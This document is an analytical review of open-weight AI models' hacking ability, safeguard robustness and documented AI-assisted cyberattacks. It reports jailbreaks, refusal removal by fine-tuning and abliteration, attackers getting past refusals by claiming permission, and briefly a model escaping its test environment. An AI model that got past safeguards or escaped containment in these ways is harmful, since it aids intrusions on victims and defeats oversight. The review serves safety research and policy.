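The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has made the most detailed public measurement of how far open models trail closed ones in a dangerous ability, in this case hacking. It ran two kinds of test on DeepSeek V4-Pro, released in April 2026, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released that June, because each was a candidate for the best open model at hacking when it came out.

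The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, breaking a website or working out what a piece of compiled software does. AISI sorts them by the experience a person would need:

- 18 suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security.
- 25 suit an apprentice with one to three years' experience.
- 19 suit a practitioner with three to ten years.
- 8 suit an expert with more than ten.

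Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

The second was "The Last Ones", a cyber range, or simulated company network built to be attacked. It has about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

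| Open model | 70 narrow tasks | 32-step network attack |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

AISI summarises this as a lag of four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it had measured internally for open models released between January and September 2025. DeepSeek's V4-Pro probably lagged by more than seven months on the range, where it fell short of a seven-month-old model that wasn't the best closed model of its day.

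GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of the attack and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. The difference matters for forecasting because a developer might fix a planning problem by accident while improving its model for ordinary office work.

AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence than the narrow-task results because it has fewer ranges than tasks. The ranges are also easier to attack than a well-defended company, with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. But AISI probably underestimates the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them. Safeguards barely affected the results, since V4-Pro refused a few tasks but attempted them when asked again.

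AISI also warns that the result doesn't predict how quickly open models will match the jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. GLM-5.2 caught up with models from before that jump after four months, but by then the best closed models had moved further ahead.

### How Kimi K3 did against the best closed models

Kimi K3 was an early test of whether open models would match that jump. Moonshot launched it as a service on 16 July and promised to release the weights by 27 July. On 23 July the British and American testing institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

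One part used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model receives a known flaw and tries to turn it into a working attack, earning credit for each stage from crashing the program to running arbitrary code on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, GLM-5.2 24.4%, and the leading American models 76.2% on average, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The most capable models reached the final stage on 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 reached it on none.

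The other part was the same 32-step attack that AISI had used for GLM-5.2:

| | Average step reached | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 in 10 |
| Most capable US models | 28.5 | 6 or 7 in 10 for the best two |

Kimi K3's results varied widely between runs, which its average doesn't show. If one run reached step 32, the other nine stopped at about step 15 on average. Still, UK AISI and CAISI conclude from the complete run that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone gives it access.

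The institutes switched off the outer safeguards on the American closed models so that refusals wouldn't hide the models' abilities. The public gets those models with the safeguards on. The comparison is therefore a fair measure of how far behind open developers are, but it exaggerates how much more help a criminal could get from an ordinary account with a closed model than from an open one. The institutes also call the evaluation preliminary, because Moonshot's hosting of the model limited them to a few tests.

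Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports similar results. Kimi K3 was much better at keeping long attacks on track than GLM-5.2, which had solved none of the challenges in one of Irregular's suites. Kimi K3 made progress on a harder set but had no verified solutions.

Kimi K3 was about three months behind on Raschka's general index, so its weakness at writing exploits needs explaining. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained it on Claude's answers, which would contain few examples of the skill because Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that American developers trained their models harder on security. If The Decoder is right, a closed model's safeguards also slow down developers who copy it, a benefit that refusal measurements leave out.

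### Other estimates of the lag

For general ability, Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had been four months behind on average since January. For each day in that period, it identified the most recent leading closed model that the best open model had caught up with. Epoch resampled the benchmark results to allow for error, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. When Epoch instead required the open model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the lag rose to six months. Both figures are defensible, but the choice of rule accounts for the two-month difference.

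Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. So Epoch found the general lag getting slightly longer, while AISI found the lag in hacking getting shorter.

Epoch thinks its four-month estimate may be too low, partly because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't practise on. For example, in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% on a public set of programming problems and GPT-5.5 scored 81.0%. On a programming test that CAISI wrote and kept private, they scored 41.7% and 78.0%. The gap may be wider on the private test simply because that test is harder. But Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, and on the private test it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

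In the newest estimate for hacking, from October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models. That is a longer lag than the four months AISI estimated for GLM-5.2 on narrow tasks. Closed models may have widened their lead after April, as AISI had warned they might. Part of the difference could also come from the date of Barry's estimate, since GLM-5.3 had been out for at least eight weeks by then.

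| Source | Ability | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Best on each day | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 a month later |

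Most of these estimates put the lag between two and seven months. Someone planning a defence could reasonably assume a lag of about half a year for hacking ability, but should expect that figure to be off by several months in either direction.

The lag may now be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* forecasts that it could reach nine months, because Chinese developers are losing access to rented chips and closed developers are making distillation harder. The article gives scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro on the main Artificial Analysis index, which differs from the one Raschka used. However, Artificial Analysis had recently changed that index in ways that lowered Chinese models' relative scores.

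### What $1,000 buys

Open models can make up for some of their weakness by being cheaper to run. AISI compared the costs of open and closed models, in pairs, on narrow tasks that both models solved every time. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, compared with $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6. These figures use the developers' advertised prices.

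| Model | Solved tasks for $1,000 | Cost of one full-length network attack | Attacks for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80 | $85 | 11 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 3,571 | $1.19 | 840 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65 | $85 | 11 |
| GLM-5.2 | 163 | $46 | 21 |

The task counts are comparable only within each pair, because the two pairs solved different sets of tasks. An "attack" here is an attempt that uses all 100 million tokens, whether or not it succeeds.

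When a model sometimes fails, the cost of an attempt is less important than the cost of a success. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, it takes 1/p attempts on average to get one success. The expected cost is

$$\text{cost per success} = \frac{c}{p}$$

If a closed model costs $85 per attempted attack and completes seven in ten, like the best model in the institutes' tests, each success costs about $121. A model that costs $1.19 per attempt would match that cost per success if it succeeded 1% of the time. Kimi K3, with one success in ten attempts, would be cheaper per success if it cost less than about $12 per attempt.

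Ten runs are too few to estimate Kimi K3's success rate with much confidence. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%, so the average number of attempts needed for a success could be anywhere from about two to 400. Small tests can also miss unreliable abilities. A model that succeeds 1% of the time would fail all 41 attempts in a 41-attempt test about two times in three. That result would not distinguish it from a model that can never succeed, yet someone who can afford thousands of attempts would almost certainly get it to succeed.

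The formula assumes that failure costs nothing beyond the attempt. If each failure also costs f, the expected cost is

$$\text{cost per success} = \frac{c + (1-p)f}{p}$$

If each failure costs $50, the reliable model's cost per success rises from $121 to $143, while the cheap model's rises from $119 to about $5,070. A cheap, unreliable model is therefore competitive only where failures cost almost nothing.

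Low prices for running models should matter most for finding and exploiting software flaws, less for intrusions and least for biology. Someone looking for a flaw in a program on their own computer can often make many attempts, because nobody else notices the failures and a script can check automatically whether an attack worked. On a live network, a failed attempt may alert the defenders and make every later one harder. In a biology laboratory, a failure can waste weeks of work and materials.

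Repetition also works only if the model has some chance of success. If a task needs a skill the model lacks, 840 attempts may all fail in the same way.

In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack.

### Cheaper tokens, cheaper tasks and more expensive training

The average price of a paid token on OpenRouter fell 83% during 2026, according to UA.News. The price per token doesn't alone determine the cost of a finished task, because a model with a lower price per token may use more tokens to reach the same answer.

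In AISI's figures, the cost gap between open and closed models depends on whether it is measured per token or per solved task. DeepSeek V4-Pro was about 71 times cheaper than Opus 4.5 for a fixed number of tokens on the range, but about 45 times cheaper per solved task, perhaps because it needed more tokens. GLM-5.2 cost a little over half as much as Opus 4.6 on the range, in line with the "roughly half" reported in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), but the gap was wider per solved task, where GLM-5.2 was 60% cheaper.

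A seller can therefore choose the unit that makes its model look cheapest, so price comparisons are disputed. Price per completed task is the better measure for a buyer if it includes the cost of failed attempts. AISI's comparison deliberately excludes failures by covering only tasks that both models always solved. On harder tasks, where the open model fails more often, its price advantage would shrink and might disappear.

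The price of a fixed level of performance has also fallen quickly, though unevenly. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks five months later, at about a forty-fifth of the cost per task. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 after four months, at two-fifths of the cost. In January 2025, Epoch AI put R1's price at about a thirtieth of o1's. These falls range from less than threefold to about 45-fold, too widely to sum up in a single rate.

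The largest training runs have become much bigger. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations in 2023 and training xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ in 2025, about 24 times as many, though it marks the Grok figure as speculative. Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴, roughly a quarter of GPT-4's total, and scores 22 points higher than GPT-4 on Epoch's index. This fits the pattern Pilz and colleagues described, in which frontier models take more compute to train each year while the compute needed to reach any given level of performance falls.

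### Who can run the largest models

Running the best open model privately requires enough fast memory to hold it:

$$\text{memory in gigabytes} = \text{parameters in billions} \times \frac{\text{bits per parameter}}{8}$$

Compressed to four bits each, Kimi K3.1 Pro's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1,400 gigabytes. A mixture-of-experts design does little to reduce the memory needed, because the model might use any of its parameters for the next token, so all of them must be quickly accessible.

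Nvidia's new Rubin chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, according to Tom's Hardware. Five of them would barely hold the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, with almost no room for the text the model is working on. Ergo takes up 550 gigabytes at four bits per weight, which would fit on two chips of that size, but Amazon's minimum is four. By the same proportion, Kimi K3.1 Pro would need about ten in practice.

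Suppose, in round figures, that each chip costs $50,000 to buy, including its share of the server, or $5 an hour to rent. Ten would cost $500,000 to buy, plus electricity and staff. Renting them would cost $50 an hour, or $1,200 a day, and the total would reach the purchase price after nearly 14 months of continuous use. A large company, a well-funded laboratory or a state could buy the machines, while a much smaller group could rent them for a week for $8,400. The smaller group would still need someone who can set up a model across ten chips, and a cloud company willing to rent to it.

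Even well-equipped users rent computing hardware. To test GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on cloud servers with Nvidia's H200, B200 and B300 chips. It also reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to check that its setup hadn't weakened the model, as a less careful user's might.

Paying a host by the token is cheaper still for most people, because the host shares its machines among many customers, while a private machine costs the same whether it is busy or idle. The $46 for a full-length attack with GLM-5.2 would pay for less than an hour on the ten rented chips. A private machine offers privacy and the freedom to alter the model, which an ordinary customer may not need but a criminal might.

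Small models avoid most of this expense but are considerably less capable. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B, which can run on a high-end gaming card, scores 20 on the index, compared with 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware trailed the frontier by a year or less. If that still holds, people can run models at home that are about a year behind the leading companies' best, while the largest open models are two to seven months behind.

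Once someone owns a graphics card, each further attempt costs only electricity. They could run a small model overnight on a task it solves once in a thousand attempts, and they would need only a program to recognise the successful attempt.

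## Whether safeguards can survive the release of weights

The monitoring, bans and repairs that protect a closed model depend on the developer's servers, so they don't extend to published weights. The same is true of filters that screen questions before they reach the model and answers before they reach the user. A developer can publish a filter alongside an open model, but whoever runs the model decides whether to switch it on. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, such filters still have some use because they prevent accidents, stop unsophisticated misuse and help honest companies build safer products.

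Trained refusals are part of the weights, so anyone who downloads the model gets them too. But refusal training mostly changes what a model does with its knowledge and leaves the knowledge in place. Further training can remove the refusals, sometimes by accident, as when a company adapts a model to its own harmless data.

### How well current safeguards hold

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) measured how easily people can alter open models. The team, led by the University of Waterloo and the nonprofit FAR.AI, tested 21 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, including five that other researchers had hardened against alteration. They tried nine kinds of alteration on each model, searching through 40 settings per kind. They scored the altered model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how fully, specifically and convincingly the answers complied.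 They counted an alteration only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test, because a model that complies with every request but has lost its abilities is little use to a criminal.

Each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one alteration. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* calls them leading models, but none had more than about 8 billion parameters. In smaller trials on larger models, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen scored 0.88 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.93, so larger models don't seem to resist alteration better. The score measures how willing a model is to answer and how detailed its answer is, but a detailed answer can still be wrong or useless.

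Some models hardly need altering before they can be misused. GLM-5.2, for example, did not refuse requests in SaferAI's tests. Z.ai published no safety framework for the model, according to The Next Web. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 would help develop software exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with. GLM-5.2 also seemed harder to manipulate through prompts than other Chinese open models. These results mostly reflect how Z.ai chose to train the model. Stronger refusals would mainly have stopped casual misuse.

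### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

If a model never learned something, nobody can revive it by removing a refusal. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this idea on biology related to bioweapons. Their team, from the nonprofit EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without the relevant text. The filtering worked in two stages:

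1. A program searched every document for terms drawn from about 24,000 documents on dual-use biology. Roughly 92% of the training documents passed this check and went straight through.
2. The strictest version of the filter deleted everything that the search had flagged. A gentler version, used in the last phase of training, sent flagged documents to a small classifier, which the team had trained partly on examples labelled by experts, and kept those it judged harmless.

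The classifier used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. The team tested the models with questions on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. A model could score 46% on the original multiple-choice test by always picking the longest answer, so the team also used a version in which the model couldn't compare the answers. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did as well as the unfiltered model on tests of unrelated knowledge and common sense.

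The team then tried to teach the missing biology back to the models, with up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as models with defences added after training. AISI considers data curation one of the two most important techniques for managing open models, though AISI helped produce this evidence.

Ten thousand steps of retraining took only about 17 hours on two of Nvidia's H200 chips, which would cost $170 at $5 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands. They think finding suitable material would be harder, because the dataset they used and its accompanying tests cost more than $200,000 to create. That might stop a lone amateur, but a state could afford it, and anyone who succeeded could publish the retrained model for others.

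Filtering also makes a model less useful for ordinary purposes. The strict filter removed more than 8% of the documents, many of them harmless, and standard tests may not reveal everything the model lost. A vaccine researcher might need some of the deleted biology as much as an attacker would. The developer has to filter before the most expensive part of training, so a mistake may mean starting again.

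### When the model can look things up

A model trained without certain facts can still use them if they appear in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. When given the relevant summary with each question, the filtered models answered well, much like the unfiltered one. Another safeguard, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its internal processing of a chosen topic. It stopped the filtered models from using the summaries, but no combination of defences worked when the team both retrained the model and gave it the summaries.

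This matters a great deal for reasoning models, which people increasingly connect to search engines. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a document is easy to find, a person could read it without the model, so the model may add little. I think this is only partly convincing. Their questions were trivial to answer given the summary, while a real project would involve finding many documents, judging which are reliable and combining them. A model might help a novice with all of that, but it might do it badly without background knowledge, just as outsiders search a field less well than experts do. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of whether large models share this weakness. Until someone runs one, it is unclear how much protection filtering gives once a model has a search tool.

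### What filtering can and can't remove

Filtering seems to work best on precise technical knowledge that appears in a small share of documents. It works poorly on general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crime, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. Success also depends on how the filtering is done. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's researchers found filtering ineffective for gpt-oss, but developers publish so little about their filters that it is hard to work out why.

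Hacking may be the hardest case, because understanding how programs fail helps people write better ones. Removing the knowledge behind attacks may therefore also remove knowledge that programmers need. Moonshot's experience with Kimi K3.1 Pro is discouraging, since removing cybersecurity data from the model's training lowered its score on a hard security benchmark only modestly. Moonshot hasn't shown that it removed everything relevant, so a more thorough filter might do better, though it might also do more harm to the model's ordinary coding.

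Developers also have commercial reasons to train dangerous skills into a model instead of filtering them out. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find software flaws, by letting it practise in controlled environments. Defenders want that skill too, and a company that filtered it out would lose them as customers.

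### Training a model to resist alteration

Other researchers accept that a model will learn dangerous material and try to make its safeguards harder to remove. They might imitate an attacker's retraining during development and adjust the weights until the refusals survive it, or they might use "unlearning", which is further training meant to suppress a topic. Unlearning would be much cheaper than filtering because a developer could apply it to a finished model.

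So far, these methods have done poorly in independent tests. Developers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training steps or examples, but Casper and colleagues put the best independently confirmed result at several hundred steps. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which fewer than 100 training examples reversed unlearning.

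Hossain and colleagues rebuilt seven published defences and applied each to three models with 8 billion parameters. None reliably withstood the full set of alterations. Two of the defences cut the Llama models' general knowledge scores from about 0.4 to below 0.1, and the models still complied with harmful requests after alteration. A ready-made model hardened with a method called TAR did slightly better. Its worst score for harmful answers was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, but its general knowledge score was 0.18 instead of 0.45, partly because it ignored the required answer format. Few people would choose a model that had lost so much ability when the original is free.

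The most encouraging result came from a test against a deliberately weak attack, limited to 64 training steps and mostly harmless data. After a defence called Booster was tuned to resist this attack, one model's score for harmful answers fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Booster failed against a full-strength attack, but it could still help a company that fine-tunes a model on customer messages and doesn't notice a few bad examples among them.

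### Putting dangerous knowledge in removable parts

Filtering forces a developer to choose between a model with virology knowledge and one without it, or to pay to train both. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) proposes a way to get both from a single training run. The work is a collaboration between Anthropic and AE Studio, a software company that also does safety research.

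Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a small module to each layer of the model for every sensitive subject. Ordinary text trains the main part of the model. The model processes virology papers using both the main part and the virology module, but training on them mainly changes the module. In the team's realistic experiments, every batch of virology text updated the module, and only about half the batches also updated the main part. The team also switched on a module at random during some of the ordinary text, so that the main part would work equally well with or without it.

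With four sensitive subjects, each such layer computes

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_1(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_{i=2}^{5} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

Here E₁ is the main part, E₂ to E₅ are the modules, and each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. The four switches give 16 versions of the model. For an open release, the developer would delete the sensitive modules from the file before publishing it, so users would have no sensitive modules to turn back on.

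To measure how much a model has forgotten, the team compared it with an ordinary model trained on everything:

$$\text{compute ratio} = \frac{\text{training the ordinary model needs to predict the text equally well}}{\text{all the training the ordinary model received}}$$

A ratio of 1 on virology text means that the model predicts the text as well as the ordinary model does, and 0.6 means that it does only as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through training. In a small experiment on children's stories, GRAM scored 0.95 on sensitive topics it was meant to keep, 0.94 on general text, and 0.61 on one topic it was meant to forget. Separate filtered models scored almost the same.

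The team then trained a model with 800 million parameters on web pages, code and scientific papers, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting a module worked about as well as never training on its subject, and the single training run used a fifth of the computation needed to train five filtered models. A developer that wants only a full model to sell and a reduced one to publish would save about half the computation, because it would otherwise need two training runs.

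GRAM also worked better than filtering when labels were imperfect. With half the training data unlabelled, the ratio on forgotten subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering. The team thinks this is probably because a module that specialises in virology also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology papers. With filtering, the whole model learns from those papers. Since no developer can label trillions of tokens perfectly, this may be GRAM's most useful advantage for open releases.

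There is much less evidence on how well GRAM withstands alteration than there is for *Deep Ignorance*. The team tried to restore the deleted subjects with about 0.5 million tokens, roughly a six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. GRAM resisted about as well as filtering did, but a determined attacker could train on far more data. Both methods removed knowledge more thoroughly as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. This trend is promising, but even the largest of these models is far smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the team ran only one experiment at each of the two largest sizes.

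Roland and colleagues also measured only how well the models predict text. They don't know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant, or whether the method can work for subjects that overlap as much as hacking and programming. Amodei cited the method as promising for open models in his July post, according to AE Studio. But Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls the results preliminary, and the company hasn't used GRAM in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will.

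### Sixteen unsolved problems

Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems in five groups. They also checked what developers had reported about each kind of safeguard for ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025.

| Group | Unsolved problems | Families that reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Which harms filtering prevents; how to filter across languages, images and larger models; whether dangerous abilities can arise from harmless text | 6 of 10 |
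| Resistance to alteration | Unlearning that lasts; teaching a model false beliefs about dangerous procedures without side effects; stopping it from using harmful documents it finds | 0 of 10 |
| Testing altered models | Shared benchmarks; which alterations to include in a worst-case test; which attacks and defences are worth testing; how to test thousands of models | 1 of 10 |
| Staged release | Whether users could reconstruct a part of the model kept on the developer's server; how to make such split models fast; whether special hardware or encryption is practical | 0 of 10 |
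| Tracing models | Watermarks that survive modification; working out which model came from which; proving how a developer trained a model | 0 of 10 |

A developer may use a safeguard without reporting it, and some of the six families mentioned data curation in only a sentence or two. Practice has also changed a little since that count in October 2025. The staged release of GLM-5.3 included two weeks of safety evaluation before Z.ai published the weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

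O'Brien and colleagues tried the false-beliefs approach by adding deliberately inaccurate biology papers to the training data. This did no better than filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores on the real biology questions. They suspect that even inaccurate papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### How closed models compare

Closed models' safeguards also fail. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers given ten tries could get past the safeguards of models released up to mid-2025 about half the time, using only inputs to the model. FAR.AI found hundreds of "universal jailbreaks", prompts that work across many kinds of harmful request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A closed model with weak safeguards may therefore offer little more protection than an open one.

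But a closed developer can make repeated attempts costly. If ten independent tries succeed half the time, each try succeeds about 7% of the time, and a patient attacker will eventually get through. Suppose the developer notices one failed attempt in five and closes the account. The attacker's chance of succeeding before losing the account is then

$$\frac{0.067}{0.067 + 0.933 \times 0.2} \approx 26\%$$

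An attacker using a closed model can open another account, but each one takes effort and leaves evidence, and the developer can patch the weakness in the meantime. With an open model, nobody else sees the failed attempts, and one success lasts as long as someone keeps a copy of the altered weights.

Filtering could also help closed models, because a jailbreak can't extract knowledge that a model lacks. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could filter the training data for the model it serves to everyone and give vetted researchers access to a library of the missing documents. A filtered model can still use documents it has never seen, which undermines filtering in an open release but would let the company decide who gets the knowledge here.

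## What cheap reasoning models change for cyberattack and defence

The tests of Kimi K3 suggest that an open model can break into a small, weakly defended network. The tests don't show whether criminals use such models, or whether victims lose more to them than to older tools. The evidence on harm comes mostly from security companies, which investigate attacks, and from AI developers, which monitor their own customers.

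### Documented attacks

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the first zero-day exploit that Google believes criminals developed with AI. A zero-day exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw the software's maker doesn't know about yet. This one let attackers skip the second step of a two-step login on a popular tool for administering computers. The criminals planned to use it against many systems at once.

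Google inferred the use of AI from the code, which had tutorial-style comments and a made-up severity score. It has high confidence that a model helped find the flaw and write the exploit, but it couldn't identify the model beyond saying it was probably not Google's own Gemini. The exploit worked only for someone who already had a valid username and password. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), the criminals' mistakes probably hindered them, and the flaw now has a patch. The case is therefore good evidence that criminals can get this kind of help from a model, but not that anyone was harmed.

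Anthropic has described more damaging attacks. In November 2025, it reported that a suspected state-sponsored group had used its closed model Claude to carry out attacks with a high degree of autonomy. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, says that criminals and lone activists now work in much the same way. It describes two groups of attackers in detail:

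- **Russian espionage.** A group that Anthropic links to the Russian hackers known as Midnight Blizzard targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts, and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.
- **Extortion.** Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters stole over a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to press the company for a ransom.

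These victims suffered real harm, but it's hard to say how much of it depended on AI's help. ShinyHunters was already known for large thefts. Anthropic also selected its most notable cases, so they don't show what ordinary misuse looks like.

RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, summarises three other sources. In June 2026, Anthropic documented growing use of models to write malware, steal passwords and extract data. In July, OpenAI reported disrupting a network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for romance scams, investment scams and impersonating the police. These were frauds against people, and no hacking was mentioned. The third source, an assessment by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, forecasts that AI will "almost certainly" continue to make intrusions more effective and efficient. The centre also expects the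 spread of open and commercial models to let less skilled people attempt them.

Most documented attacks still depend heavily on people. The Russian security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University examined 55 cases of AI use in cyberattacks, according to Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700*. Models acted autonomously or nearly so in only five, and those included legal searches for flaws and tests in which a model escaped its test environment. Models directly carried out or coordinated most of the operations Anthropic described, but Anthropic had picked those operations because they were unusual.

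### Why most known cases involve closed models

RUSI notes that most documented misuse has involved closed models. Criminals may prefer closed models because they work better, or they may use open models just as much, but on machines where no developer can see the misuse.

Attackers go to a lot of trouble to use closed models. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes tools that register premium accounts automatically, pool many accounts behind one connection and disguise the browsers that attackers use. Google also found that Xanthorox, a criminal service that claimed to have its own model, relied on jailbroken commercial ones. Another tool, MONST3R-AI, runs on stolen OpenAI, Anthropic and Google access keys, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* (2026). The keys' owners pay for the scans, so the low price of open models doesn't attract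 the tool's users.

Closed models' safeguards may not deter many criminals either. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, analysed prompt logs that the security company Cisco Talos had collected from attackers' own machines. Attackers usually got past refusals just by claiming to have permission. But the logs came from programs such as Claude Code and Gemini that connect to cloud models, so they would mostly miss attackers who run models locally. In one case, an attacker gave up on a model that refused and finished the job with an uncensored one.

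A difference in visibility could produce the pattern RUSI describes even if criminals had no preference between open and closed models. Suppose they carry out 1,000 attacks with each, and investigators identify the model in 20% of the closed-model attacks and 2% of the open-model attacks. Investigators would document 200 closed cases and 20 open ones, so open models would appear in only 9% of known cases, although criminals used them in half of all attacks. Investigators would see the same 9% if criminals used open models in only 9% of attacks and both kinds of misuse were equally visible.

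Attackers have now used open models in some confirmed cases. Acronis' *BOSSAI* (November 2026) describes a lone operator in Taiwan who built a system of 12 AI agents and targeted hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. Commercial models helped build the infrastructure, but both they and ordinary Chinese open models refused to look for flaws or exploit them. The operator turned to "abliterated" models, open models with their refusals removed, and ran them locally. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that a search for "abliterated" on Hugging Face returns more than 8,000 models.

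Acronis, which sells security software, confirmed breaches at universities and emergency services. The stolen data included case records from Taipei's emergency dispatch system and about 206,800 residential phone records from Mexico, according to Cybernews' *Single hacker uses 12 AI agents to launch global cyberattacks*. The local models were weaker than the commercial ones and made many mistakes, so the commercial models' refusals hindered this operator, though perhaps only because the operator never showed them a fake authorisation letter. Acronis doesn't know how those models would have responded to one.

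In another attack, Operation Snowball, an agent running on DeepSeek Flash spent more than two weeks attacking a European telecoms provider and 13 organisations it hosted. Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* reports that the attacker used a jailbreak prompt of about 78,000 characters, and that the logs contained no refusals. The agent claimed to have reached millions of patient records, but Malbear Labs, which discovered the operation, doesn't say whether it checked this with the victims. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that the security company CrowdStrike found hackers using DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. It isn't clear in either case whether the attackers ran the model themselves or used DeepSeek's own service, where DeepSeek could have seen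 their activity.

The way each attack came to light suggests that the difference in visibility is large:

| Attack | How it came to light | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit for a two-step login | Google analysed the criminals' code | Unknown |
| Russian espionage and ShinyHunters thefts | Anthropic investigated its own users | Claude (closed) |
| Cambodian scam network | OpenAI reported disrupting it | ChatGPT (closed) |
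| BOSSAI | Acronis found a misconfigured server | Open models for the attacks, commercial ones for building the system |
| Operation Snowball | Malbear Labs found an unprotected directory | DeepSeek Flash (open) |

Both detailed cases involving open models were discovered because the attacker left a server exposed. A more careful attacker might have left no evidence of which model was used. When agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company recorded more than 17,000 of their actions but still couldn't tell whether the model behind them was open or closed. The public found out only because OpenAI disclosed that the models were its own.

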